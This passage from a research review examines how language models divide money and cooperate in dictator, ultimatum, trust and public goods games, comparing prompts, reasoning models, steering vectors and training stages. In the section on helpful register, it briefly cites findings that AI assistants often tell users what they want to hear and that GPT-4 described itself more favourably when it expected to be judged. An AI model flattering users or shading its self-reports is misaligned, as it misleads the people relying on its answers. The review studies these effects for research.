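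Payoff scale also changed the effect of personas. When no payoff in the prompt exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when told "You are selfish" than when told "You are cooperative". For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, this reversed at larger scales. The payoffs were penalties to minimise, which may have confused the models. Even if so, the effect's dependence on scale is a problem for anyone who measures cooperation at only one scale.

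Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, found no effect of stakes in their trust and ultimatum games. They changed the value of each point from 50 cents to 5,000 dollars but kept the number of points the same. Models may therefore respond more to the numbers in a game than to how much money those numbers represent, although the two experiments also used different games and models.

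### Ten models and five pots

Polachek and colleagues ran the largest test of stakes in the fairness games. They copied Andersen and colleagues' ultimatum experiment, whose pots of 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 rupees were worth between 1.6 and 1,600 hours of local wages. They added a pot of 200,000 rupees (about 2,400 US dollars today) and a matching dictator game. In half of the prompts they told the model it already had 493 rupees, and in the other half they told it that it had none.

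The table gives the average share offered or given by people and some of the ten models. (The names are the paper's own, but its list of model identifiers suggests that "GPT-5.1" was GPT-5 and "Opus 4.1" was Opus 4.5.)

| Player and game | 20 rupees | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, ultimatum | 24% | 17% | 14% | 12% | – |
| GPT-5.1, ultimatum | 50% | 44% | 43% | 42% | 48% |
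| GPT-5.1, dictator | 46% | 39% | 13% | 27% | 47% |
| Sonnet 4.5, ultimatum | 39% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| Sonnet 4.5, dictator | 50% | 50% | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Opus 4.1, ultimatum | 23% | 37% | 8% | 14% | 13% |
| Opus 4.1, dictator | 5% | 10% | 1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, ultimatum | 6% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0% |

Andersen and colleagues wanted responders to face low offers, so they told proposers that "a proposer should offer the minimum possible amount" if the responder only cares about money. Because of this argument, people offered only 19% on average, about half the usual 40%. Given the same argument, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 still offered more than people on average, while Kimi K1.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro offered much less.

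Five of the ten models (GPT-3.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.1) offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, although GPT-3.5 did not do so at the largest pot. Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five don't understand that a responder can reject an offer.

That is one explanation, but the two prompts also differ in how they argue for a low offer. The ultimatum prompt adds that a responder who wants money will accept anything above zero. GPT-4 may have followed this argument, since it gave 48% to 50% as dictator but offered only 17% to 32% as proposer. The classification also fits Sonnet 4.5 imperfectly. The model is classed among the five that don't understand the game, yet with 2,000 rupees it offered twice as much as proposer as it gave as dictator.

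Only Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a steadily smaller share of the pot in the ultimatum game as the pot grew. Polachek and colleagues suggest that the model can take the value of the stakes into account. But its offers were so small, averaging about 1 rupee from the smallest pot and 3 from the next, that the decline may be mostly arithmetic. A proposer who offers one rupee from every pot gives 5% of 20 rupees and 0.5% of 200.

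The shares given by the other models mostly rose and fell as the pot grew. Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half of 200 rupees, a fifth of 2,000 and half of 200,000 in all 300 answers at each of these pots. None of the formulas above can produce that pattern. A straight-line fit can hide such swings. Under the basic prompt, the line fitted to Opus 4.1's ultimatum offers fell with pot size at almost the same rate as the line for people, but its actual offers rose from 23% to 37% of the pot and then dropped to 8%.

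Nine models made lower ultimatum offers when told that they had 493 rupees. The drop was 15 percentage points for GPT-4 and Kimi, 9 for GPT-4o and about 1 for Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. In the human experiment, wealth made no significant difference. Inequality aversion doesn't explain the models' reaction, since a proposer who is already well off has, if anything, more reason to share. The comparison with people is imperfect because they had earned their money in an earlier task, in amounts ranging from 37 to 1,280 rupees.

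A small change of wording often mattered more than wealth or stakes. The basic prompt began by asking the model to respond as if it were human, and a second version repeated the request near the end. The repetition raised Kimi's offers by about 30 points, Opus 4.1's by 21 and GPT-4's by 15, and lowered Sonnet's by 7. For comparison, a tenfold increase in the pot lowered people's offers by less than 5 points. Experiments on the effect of stakes therefore need several wordings at every pot size. Tests of the amount and unit in dictator games, such as those by Einwiller and colleagues, also need several wordings for each condition.

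### Disguising the dictator game

Cook and colleagues kept the payoffs of their dictator game but changed the story, a technique they call *prompt masking*. In one version, the user has come back from Japan with yen that a currency service would exchange for the full pot in dollars. A friend wants to buy the yen, and the user "can offer him the yen at a discount of p." If the friend refuses, the user exchanges the yen at the full rate.

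If the yen are worth 100 dollars, a discount of 0.3 leaves the user with 70 dollars and saves the friend 30, as if a dictator had given away 30% of the pot. The selfish choice is to offer no discount. In another version, a landlord's adviser is asked how much to cut a tenant's rent, and in a third, the question is what discount a currency trader should offer an institutional buyer.

The masked prompts mostly ask for advice, so the fairest comparison is with the unmasked adviser prompt. These are the fitted shares when the prompt doesn't ask for a rationale:

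| Model | Unmasked adviser | Landlord's rent cut | Yen sold to an acquaintance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Phi 4 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Three of the five models gave less under both masks. When OLMo 2 also had to explain its answer, its yen discount fell further, to about 0.17. The fall is especially convincing for the two reasoning versions of Phi 4. The unmasked prompt reminded the adviser that the player wanted as many points as possible, and the yen prompt left this out, so one would expect their recommendations to rise.

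Two results don't fit the general pattern. Phi 4 recommended selling the yen at about half price, so this mask did not change its answer. Gemma 3, which recommended giving nothing in the plain game, recommended a 13% rent cut.

Both Llama 4 models recommended a discount of zero in the yen and trader versions. Llama 4 Scout offered 45% as Player A in the unmasked game but recommended only 1% as an adviser, so nearly all of the drop from 45% to zero could come from the change of role.

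Cook and colleagues designed the masks partly to increase social distance, because people give less to those who feel remote from them. Their data cast some doubt on social distance as the explanation. Changing the yen buyer from the user's best friend to an acquaintance moved no model's recommendation by more than about 2 points. They also say that finding masks that worked took a lot of trial and error, so their results show that some masks lower giving, but not how often a mask picked at random would do so.

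A mask can also change what is fair, even though the payoffs stay the same. Someone who divides a windfall with a stranger has an obvious reason to consider half. Someone selling currency has a market price to go by, and few people would say that she must sell at half of it to be fair. If a model recommends giving half in the plain game but no discount on the yen, it may have abandoned its standard of fairness or applied a different one. To find out which, the experimenter would have to ask the model, as a judge, what discount is fair. If it judges half to be fair in the plain game and no discount to be fair for the yen, its recommendations match its judgments in both versions.

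### Models that reason before they answer

A third kind of change leaves the stakes and the story alone and gives the model room to think. Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared four such models with counterparts that answer directly. They ran each model 100 times in each of six games, including two that need a short explanation:

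- In the prisoner's dilemma, both players have 100 points. Each either keeps them or gives them to the other, who receives double.
- In the public goods game, four players have 100 points each. Each either keeps them or puts them into a pool, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Contributing 100 points returns only 50 to the contributor, but if everyone contributes, everyone ends up with 200.

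The first figure in each cell is for the model without reasoning, and the second is for its reasoning counterpart:

| Game | GPT-4o and o1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Thinking | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator, share given | 50%, 42% | 47%, 30% | 49%, 28% | 41%, 32% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperated | 95%, 16% | 96%, 3% | 3%, 0% | 100%, 96% |
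| Public goods, contributed | 96%, 20% | 100%, 2% | 23%, 0% | 99%, 93% |

Every reasoning model cooperated less than its non-reasoning counterpart in all three games. The size of the drop varied greatly, and it was small for Claude in the two group dilemmas. Claude also provides the cleanest comparison in the table because the experimenters switched reasoning on and off in the same model, whereas GPT-4o and o1 may differ in other parts of their training.

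A second experiment avoids that problem for GPT-4o too. When Li and Shirado made it write out 15 steps of reasoning before choosing, its contributions to the public good fell from 96% to 33%. Contributions fell by a similar amount when the researchers asked it to reflect on its answer and respond again. That request might suggest to a model that its first answer was wrong, but the 15-step version contains no such hint.

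The losses accumulate when the game repeats. Over ten rounds of the public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o players gained 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 players. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its own points while GPT-4o contributed, and GPT-4o's contributions then declined. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports the same tendency in public goods games where players could join an institution that sanctions others. Reasoning models free-rode substantially more than conventional models, which almost never did.

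Reasoning affected punishment less consistently. In one game, the model watches one participant take points from another and can pay 6 points to remove 30 from the taker. GPT-4o punished the taker in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. With reasoning, Gemini's rate fell from 100% to 81%, while DeepSeek's rose from 95% to 100%. The lowest ultimatum offer DeepSeek would accept also rose with reasoning, from 10 points out of 100 to 22, while o1's fell slightly, from 10 to 7.

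### Self-interest or a correct answer?

Li and Shirado borrow their title from a 2012 study by Rand and colleagues, who found that people who decided faster in a public goods game were more cooperative. They see a parallel in the models' behaviour, with post-training making a model's first response generous and reasoning then leading it to put individual gain ahead of the group.

The dictator results count against the idea that reasoning reveals an underlying selfishness in the models. Keeping everything is the easiest selfish strategy to work out in any of these games, yet the four reasoning models gave away between 28% and 42%. DeepSeek-R1's average of 28% matches the human average in Engel's data, although its answers varied much less than people's. R1 also paid every time to punish someone on a stranger's behalf, which a selfish player would never do.

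A different explanation is that a reasoning model treats the game as a problem with a correct answer. In the prisoner's dilemma, the textbook answer is to defect. DeepSeek-R1's results provide some support for this explanation. It gave 28% under Li and Shirado's neutral prompt but almost nothing in Polachek and colleagues' dictator game, where the instructions explained that the smallest gift earns the most. A selfish player wouldn't need that explanation to give little. The prompts also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

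One of R1's written traces from the ultimatum game shows the same search. With 20 rupees to divide, it writes "Maybe the answer expected here is 1", then notes that the prompt asks for a human response, switches between several amounts and settles on 5. It seems to be working out which answer is expected at least as much as how much to keep.

Reasoning also makes models more cooperative when cooperating is in their own interest. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) included a "harmony game", in which cooperating is the better choice for the individual player. The reasoning models cooperated every time, while the models without reasoning did not. So reasoning makes models follow the payoffs more accurately, as both a selfish player and a diligent student would, rather than simply making them hostile.

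The two explanations may differ less than they seem to. Li and Shirado's prompts never tell the model to earn as much as possible, so a model that solves for the highest payoff has supplied that goal itself. In one run, the last reasoning step GPT-4o listed was ensuring self-interest. A person paired with such a model loses the same amount whether its choice came from self-interest or from treating the game as a task of maximizing points.

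The explanations predict different results when the experimenter changes who benefits. A self-interested model should change its choices depending on whether its points go to a charity, to its user or to nobody, while a model that is solving an exercise should give the same answer each time. Mikaelson and colleagues' results for gambles look more like the second pattern, but nobody seems to have run the test with dictator, ultimatum or trust games.

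Asking the reasoning model to judge which split is fair would also help, as it would with personas. If DeepSeek-R1 gives 28 points out of 100 but judges 50 to be fair, reasoning has changed its play but not its standard of fairness. If it judges 28 to be fair, reasoning has either lowered that standard or led the model to treat the fairness question as another arithmetic problem.

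## Learned norm, helpful register or recalled literature

GPT-4o gave away exactly 50 of its 100 dollars in every dictator game that Wang and colleagues ran. This kind of generosity has at least three possible explanations. The model may have learned that equal division is fair, and may apply that rule when it plays. Post-training may have made it accommodating, so that it gives generously regardless of which split it would judge fair. Or the prompt may resemble a famous experiment closely enough that the model reproduces an answer from the literature.

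The explanations imply different player-judge gaps. A model that follows a fairness norm should have a gap near zero. An accommodating model should have a positive gap when the recipient is someone it is trained to please. A model that repeats the literature could have a negative gap. If it answers "half" when asked what is fair and gives the human average of 28% as a player, its gap is −0.22, the same as people's.

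### What each explanation predicts

The predictions below are inferences from the three explanations, and a defender of any of them could reasonably dispute a cell or two.

| Observation | Fairness norm | Helpful register | Recalled literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Half | Half, or whatever the user seems to favour | Half, with experiments cited in support |
| Dictator gift | Half, whoever the recipient is | Large if the user receives it, possibly above half | A textbook figure: zero, 28% or half |
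| Lowest offer accepted | Well above zero | Near zero, unless the model bargains for its user | Zero from game theory, or 20% to 30% from experiments |
| Advice to a dictator | Half | Keep the money | A textbook figure, with reasons to match |
| Play in a disguised game | Half, if half is still fair | Unchanged, if the same person still benefits | The textbook figure and the citations disappear |

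Recall of the literature is the hardest explanation to refute because the literature contains so many figures. A model that gives nothing could be repeating game theory's prediction, and one that gives half could be repeating the most common fair answer, so the size of the gift is poor evidence for recall. Whether the model cites the literature and whether its gift changes when the game is disguised are better evidence.

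A fairness norm explains the equal split, the most common result in dictator games. It does not easily explain why GPT-4o is willing to accept 1 dollar out of 100, unless the model has a norm for dividing money but none for refusing it. It also does not easily explain offers above half, or why some models offer more to people than to AIs.

A helpful register explains those results better, but it doesn't explain why so many models stop at exactly half. A follow-up test in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* suggests that this isn't just a quirk of old models. The test gave greedy and selfless personas to four newer models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 nano, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). Selfless proposers should have kept at most 30% of the pot, but the models did not consistently do so. If they were generous mainly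 to be accommodating, they should have found the selfless role easy. This is weak evidence, because the test had only 10 simulations per condition and the models differed from each other.

Gifts also change with mood. Tak and colleagues ran dictator games with pots of 5 to 15 dollars and induced sadness in two ways. Both methods raised giving in the reasoning models, as in people, while the effect in other models was weaker and less consistent. A model could have learned this association from text about sad people, so the result fits broad learning from human behaviour better than a fixed rule of halving the pot.

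### If the assistant serves its user

The helpful register makes its sharpest prediction when the user's position in the game changes. The argument goes like this:

1. Post-training rewards answers that users like.
2. If the user is the recipient, a large gift is good for the user, so the model should give generously.
3. If the user is the dictator, keeping the money is good for the user, so the model should advise keeping it.
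4. The same habit therefore produces a high gift and low advice, without any view about fairness.

Cook and colleagues discuss a version of the first step, suggesting that a model may give up a better payoff for an answer that pleases the user or looks socially desirable. They cite Salecha and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 described itself as more extroverted and emotionally stable when the context suggested that someone would judge its answers. They also cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that five AI assistants often told users what they wanted to hear.

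Their own dictator games provide a rough check of whether the models serve the user. A model that does should give the most to the user, less to Player B, and recommend giving the least when it acts as adviser. None of the ten models clearly shows this order. Llama 4 Scout comes closest, but it gave the user and Player B almost the same share. Both Mistral Small models gave more to Player B than to the user.

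The adviser prompt reminded models that Player A wanted points, which could lead even a model with a strong fairness norm to recommend low amounts. The low recommendations from some models are therefore not clear support.

Models whose advice and play agree are a more serious problem. OLMo 2, Phi 4 and the small Mistral v0.3 stayed at roughly half in every role, even with the reminder about points. Gemma 3 stayed at zero in every role. Neither pattern looks like loyalty to the user. The models near half may be following a norm, or they may answer "half" to anything that looks like a division. If the second explanation is right, most of them should also fail to notice the stated goal.

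A defender of the helpful register could reply that a good adviser may think its client would rather be decent than rich, so generous advice can be helpful too. That is plausible, but it makes the explanation nearly impossible to refute unless the prompt states what the client wants. A defender could also reply that the register is a general politeness towards people, whoever the user is. This version predicts larger offers to people than to AIs. The prediction held for all five of Gu's consumer products and four of Araujo and Uhlig's six models, but Gemma 3 offered people much less than it offered AIs.

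A better experiment would keep the stated goal constant and change only the user's position. The user would receive the model's gift in one version, a stranger would receive it in another, and in a third the user would be the dictator and ask the model for advice. In separate runs of the third version, the user could say that she wants to keep as much as possible, say that she wants to be fair, or not mention her aims. If the model's generosity comes from a helpful register, its advice should follow her wishes, and it should give more to the user than to the stranger. If it comes from a learned fairness norm, the model should give both the same amount.

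### Reasons taken from the literature

When Cook and colleagues asked the models to explain their choices, they tended to mention fairness and the research on ultimatum games. Phi 4 referred to outside literature and warned that a low offer could provoke negative feelings. When the researchers pressed it on why it hadn't chosen the selfish offer, it defended its choice as closer to human behaviour. That is an odd defence for a player, since the rules don't require it to behave like an average human, and it makes more sense if the model was treating the game as an exam question about what people do.

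Gemma 3 also cited the literature, but to support offering zero. Models seem to cite the same research for opposite choices, so exposure to it can't by itself explain why one model gives half and another gives nothing. Something else must determine which part of the literature a model uses.

Disguised games provide some evidence that recall affects models' choices as well as their explanations. Several models gave less when Cook and colleagues presented the dictator game as a currency or rent problem. The researchers read the models' reasoning and concluded that the disguise worked at least partly by leading the models away from the academic literature. But a disguise can also change which split is fair, and that could account for some of the drop in giving.

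Cook and colleagues found something similar outside the fairness games, in a job-search problem that economists use to study patience. The player sees one wage offer at a time and either accepts it permanently or waits for a better one. Many models immediately recognised this as the McCall search model, named after the economist who proposed it in 1970, so the researchers also presented it as a market for selling an asset. They estimated each model's *discount factor*, which is near 1 for a very patient player and near 0 for a very impatient one.

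Relative to the asset version, the familiar job-search wording raised the estimate by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and 0.24 for Gemma 3, but lowered it by 0.52 for OLMo 2 and 0.38 for Phi 4. Cook and colleagues suggest that these shifts may measure the effect of knowing the literature, though they allow for other interpretations. If they are right, recognising a famous problem changes behaviour substantially but not in a predictable direction. We would then expect masking a game to reduce giving in some models and increase it in others.

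A model's stated reasons are weak evidence, since it can add a citation after choosing an amount. Asking the model in a separate conversation whether a prompt resembles a known experiment would be more informative. If giving falls only in disguised games that the model fails to identify, recall is a good explanation. If it falls just as much in disguised games that the model does identify, the new story is probably changing the answer in some other way.

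### Internal features behind a gift

The evidence so far comes from changing prompts and observing the answers. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* instead reports an experiment that changes the activity inside Llama 3.1 8B while it plays. This can show that some part of the activity causes the gift rather than merely accompanying it.

The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into a large number of simpler components called *features*. At any moment only a few features are active, and many of them correspond to something recognisable. The procedure has these steps:

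1. Run the dictator game with two prompts that differ in one word. The model is "a generous decision maker" in one and "a selfish decision maker" in the other.
2. Record the internal activity at the end of each prompt, in each of the model's 32 layers, and subtract the selfish activity from the generous activity.
3. Score every feature by how far this difference points in the feature's direction.
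4. Repeat with eight other pairs of prompts, which change the pot, the adjectives or the wording of the task. Keep a feature only if it scores highly for all nine pairs and always in the same direction.
5. Rank the remaining features and keep the top 2,048, or 0.024% of all the features in the model.

In symbols, if $\delta$ is the difference in activity at some layer and $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, the score is:

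$$A_i = \delta \cdot d_i$$

The fourth step matters because a single pair of prompts would also pick up features that react to a particular word or amount. A feature that separates "generous" from "selfish" but not "prosocial" from "egoistic" is probably reacting to the specific words.

The researchers then tested whether these features affect the gift. In *activation patching*, the model plays under the generous prompt while its selected features take the values they had under the selfish prompt, and vice versa. The swap moved the gifts strongly towards those of the opposite persona, which it should not have done if the features only accompanied generosity.

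The researchers compared each feature's activity on reasoning tasks, such as school mathematics, with its activity on quick judgments, such as whether a film review is positive. Swapping the 328 features most associated with reasoning lowered the generous persona's gift by 10.3 percentage points. Swapping 327 features associated with quick judgments lowered it by 1.0 point, and swapping a random set of the same size from the unclassified candidates lowered it by 0.6.

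The researchers also looked at which words each feature makes more likely. Of the features that promote words about strategy, they classed 67.4% as self-interested (words such as "zero" and "minimal") and 32.6% as fairness-related (words such as "split" and "equal"). Most of the fairness features were among those associated with reasoning. The researchers suggest a parallel with people, who may need deliberate control to overcome a selfish impulse, but they stress that their labels are only descriptive.

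A less interesting interpretation is that features active in mathematics may simply handle numbers, and the answer in this game is a number. The word lists that define the labels count "50" as fairness and "0" as self-interest. The researchers also measure the gift from next-token probabilities, so a feature that makes "50" more likely will move the gift towards half, whether it represents fairness or just the number 50.

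The trust game doesn't settle this. Adding the generous-minus-selfish pattern to the model's activity while it played sender without a persona raised the amount it sent from 16.4% of its money to 43.2%, and subtracting the pattern lowered it to 2.8%. The effect is large, and the trust game wasn't used to find the features, but a push towards "50" would also raise the amount sent.

The dictator games in which the gift changes value before it reaches the recipient could distinguish the two readings. Equal payoffs require giving 80 of 100 dollars when each dollar is worth 25 cents to the recipient, but only 20 when each is worth 4 dollars. Adding the pattern raised the gift in both versions. If gifts stop rising near 80 and 20, that would suggest that the features represent equal payoffs, while stopping near 50 in both games would suggest a habit of giving half.

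The features come from contrasting two personas in a model that had already gone through post-training. They show what the model uses to switch between generous and selfish play, but even the best outcome would not show whether it learned to be generous from ordinary text, human ratings or articles about dictator games. A natural next step would be to look for the same features in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

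### Steering towards fairness and towards altruism

Cook and colleagues used a simpler method that needs no autoencoder. They gave the model the same problem twice, once after the sentence "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and once after "You are a fair and equitable agent". The average difference in the model's internal activity over many such pairs of prompts is a *control vector*. Adding or subtracting this vector during play pushes the model towards one description or the other.

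The researchers built the vector entirely from the currency-trading version of the game, then applied it to the plain dictator game. Pushing the models towards rational optimising moved offers towards zero in Phi 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and OLMo 2, and pushing them the other way moved offers towards half. Gemma 3, which otherwise always offered nothing, made more equal offers when the researchers pushed it to extreme levels.

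This transfer is some evidence that recall isn't the whole explanation. The trading prompts don't look like a dictator game, yet they contain enough about fairness to change how the models play one. So these models seem to distinguish fair from self-interested choices in general, even without recognising the experiment. The transfer doesn't show that they rely on this distinction in default play, because almost any strong enough intervention can change an answer.

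In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) started even further from the money games, with 50 everyday moral dilemmas about things like charity, volunteering and helping coworkers. Qwen 2.5-7B answered each one under five instructions to be altruistic and five to be self-interested. Sun and Zhang used the average difference in the model's activity between the two sets of instructions as an "altruism" vector, which they added while the model played six games.

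| Strength of the altruism vector | Average dictator gift out of 100 dollars |
|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 15 |
| 3 | 55 |

Subtracting the vector had a weak effect, and subtracting a lot of it even raised the gifts. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one scale inside the model. Strong steering also made the text less coherent, so the odd results it produced may just be noise.

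The unsteered gift of 15 dollars is surprisingly low, given that Qwen 2.5 7B gave more than people did in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The prompts differ, and Sun and Zhang also asked for a justification. They describe their model as a "base model", which may only mean the model before steering. If they used the version without post-training, that could partly explain the low gift. Either way, a baseline that varies this much between experiments is weak evidence of a model's natural generosity.

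The average gift of 55 dollars is more than half. This vector, built from answers about making sacrifices to benefit other people, moved gifts past an equal split, while the generous pattern in Llama 3.1 8B moved them towards one. The models and methods differ, so the contrast may mean nothing. But it suggests a test that could help distinguish a fairness norm from a helpful register. An experimenter could build a fairness vector and a helpfulness vector in the same model, remove each one during default play, and see which removal lowers the gift more.

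Sun and Zhang also built a vector for expecting altruism from others. It changed the model's predictions about another player's gift more than the original altruism vector did, so the model's own giving and its predictions about others seem at least partly separate. If default gifts were only recalled facts about human givers, the two would probably change together.

Their results on language are a reason to be careful about using rationales as evidence. In the dictator game, the model's explanations changed along with its gifts. The word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer when they subtracted the altruism vector at a strength of 3, and 0.02 times when they added it. But in a trust game played after a betrayal, stronger steering with a forgiveness vector made the model's answers sound more forgiving while it sent less money. It justified sending only about 30 dollars as a measured way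 to rebuild confidence.

### Retraining a model to play differently

Further training can also change how a model plays. Kumar and colleagues trained OLMo on synthetic articles about AI users that they wrote for their trust games. Before this training, OLMo sent an unfamiliar person 2.30 dollars out of 10. It sent 3.40 dollars after training on articles about helpful users and 1.10 dollars after training on articles about exploitative ones.

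This shows that ordinary descriptive text can make a model give more or less, without human ratings or training in how to play a game. A model therefore doesn't need a helpful register from post-training to become more generous. That register may still be the main source of generosity in commercial models, whose post-training is far more extensive than the training on articles these copies received. The effect on dictator gifts was also less stable, since the copies trained on articles about exploitative users varied considerably between training runs.

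The same method could test recall. A researcher could train a model on synthetic articles reporting that people in dictator games usually give 70%, then have it play both the plain and the masked game. If its gift rose only in the plain game, the model would be repeating the reported result. If the amount it judged fair also rose, recalled literature would start to become hard to distinguish from a learned norm.

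*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* uses fine-tuning more directly, to give models either rational or moral preferences. It also compares the original instructions for a set of games with a machine-optimised version. In four sequential prisoner's dilemmas, where one player moves after seeing the other's choice, GPT-4o made one type of choice (apparently cooperating after the other player has defected) at rates between 0.86 and 1.00 under the original instructions, but at most 0.08 under the optimised ones. New instructions alone can evidently change play as much as one might hope retraining would, so the baseline in such work needs care.

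*Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on economics problems, first with worked answers and then with rewards. The training set has about 1,800 problems, including 250 on *backward induction* (reasoning from the last move to the first, which yields the smallest possible offer in an ultimatum game) and 250 on strategies that sustain cooperation by threatening punishment. A model trained this way would be a good subject for the player-judge comparison. If it gave less as a player but still judged an even split to be fair, economic training would have changed its play but not its norm.

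All of this work shows that training can produce or remove generosity, but not which training produced the generosity a model had to begin with. Finding that out requires comparing the same model at different stages of training.

### Before and after post-training

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version is the most direct way to find out when a model learned to be generous. A narrow search found no such comparison for the dictator or ultimatum game, though it may have missed one. Related work covers a trust game, several other cooperation games, and the prediction of human choices.

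*Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) found that models recommended fairly equal splits in a task like the dictator game. The paper proposed that larger models suggest more conventionally fair actions because they are better at picking up common patterns, and that training text contains many examples of fair dealing. On this view, models learn the norm before post-training.

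Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predicted 10,050 human decisions. They measured how closely the probability a model assigned to each possible choice, such as "accept" or "reject", tracked what people did.

| Type of decision | Base model predicts better | Post-trained model predicts better |
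|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 pairs | 22 pairs |
| First round of bargaining | 32 pairs | 61 pairs |
| One-shot games with two options each | 14 pairs | 57 pairs |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 pairs | 62 pairs |

In the bargaining game, a relative of the ultimatum game, players take turns proposing how to divide a sum. Post-training usually improved predictions for the first round, when players had no history to react to, but the base models were much better at predicting later rounds. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training makes models predict the behavior people approve of, which helps only where people behave that way.

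But "what people approve of" is ambiguous when applied to generosity. The paper describes approved behaviour as cooperative and fair, but measures it in the one-shot games by closeness to the *Nash equilibrium*, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Post-trained models were closer to it, with an average correlation of 0.41 against 0.28 for base models. The two standards conflict in a dictator game, where the equilibrium gift is zero and the approved gift is half. Predicting what people do is also a different task from playing. For both reasons, we can't tell from this result whether post-training would make a model give more or less as dictator.

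The paper does describe a mechanism that could turn a human-like range of gifts into an almost uniform one. In a standard form of training on human ratings, the trained model's probability of giving an answer $x$ is:

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\tau}$$

Here $\pi_0(x)$ is the probability before this training, $r(x)$ is the rating that the answer receives, and a smaller $\tau$ lets the ratings change the model more. Suppose a base model's gifts resemble people's, and raters like an equal split best. With invented ratings and $\tau = 0.5$, the gifts change like this:

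| Gift out of 100 dollars | Before | Rating | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0 | 2% |
| 30 | 25% | 1 | 10% |
| 50 | 30% | 2 | 86% |
| 100 | 5% | 1 | 2% |

The average gift rises from 27.50 dollars to about 48, and most of the variety disappears. In this example, the text supplies the possible answers and the ratings determine which ones the model favors, so both contribute to the result. Raters could also teach the model a norm, if they reward the equal split because it is fair, or a register, if they reward whatever is pleasant to read. Comparing base and post-trained models can show when the generosity appeared, but the other tests are needed to show what kind it is.

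For models as players, the closest test is *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026). It compared seven families of small open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at three stages of training. These were the base model, the model after *supervised fine-tuning* on example answers, and the model after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played each other for 200 rounds in seven games. Models from the later stages cooperated less, although they should have cooperated more if post-training were the source of generosity.

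These are averages over the payoff settings in the paper's main comparison, with the last 40 rounds visible to the players:

| Game | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation: pay a cost to benefit two others | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Public goods | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Shared resource: take less | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Volunteer to pay for a shared benefit | 76% | 47% | 40% |
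| Join a project that needs enough members | 87% | 76% | 78% |

Base models were also the most cooperative on average in the trust game, which has one investor and two receivers. Part of the difference comes from how models react to each other over time. Seeing 40 past rounds instead of 2 lowered cooperation by about 8 percentage points in fine-tuned models and 11 in models with the later training, but by only about 1 point in base models. This effect is too small to explain most of the roughly 40-point gap in the donation game.

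The base models' cooperation in the donation game is weak evidence of concern for others, because it hardly responded to the payoffs. It stayed between 53% and 54% while the benefit to others fell from 2.4 times the cost to 1.1 times. A model that picked one of the two options at random would look much the same. Random choice can't fully explain the base models' behavior, since their cooperation reached 87% in another game and some of them reacted to past rounds. Still, it would be a mistake to conclude that base models are generous and post-training makes them selfish.

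Repeated play also differs greatly from a single gift to a stranger. For one-shot decisions, Liu and colleagues highlight the comparison between models after fine-tuning and after later preference or reward training. The later training raised cooperation in the public goods game by 8.6 points, but lowered it by 1.7 in the donation game and 3.9 in the trust game. The last two changes are smaller than the typical variation between model families. So the later stage, where a habit of pleasing people might seem most likely to develop, had no consistent effect on one-shot cooperation. The habit could still come from fine-tuning, because the example answers used there are already polite and helpful.

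Post-training can also involve several different treatments. Liu and colleagues followed one model family through seven stages and found that a later round of training on following instructions raised cooperation again, in both one-shot and repeated play. Two "post-trained" models can therefore have had training that affected their cooperation quite differently.

The missing experiment would run a base model and its post-trained versions through the same dictator game and ask each what is fair. The main difficulty is that a base model continues text, so its role depends on the prompt. "The participant kept 100 dollars minus" makes it predict a person, while "You have 100 dollars" may continue as a story, an exam question or a forum post. An experimenter would need to try several prompt formats on every model and check that the base model's gift responds to the payoffs. If the base model gave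 half under most formats, and less when giving became more expensive, the equal split would very likely come from its training text. If its gifts varied as much as people's do and only the post-trained versions consistently gave half, the ratings or example answers used in post-training would be the better explanation.
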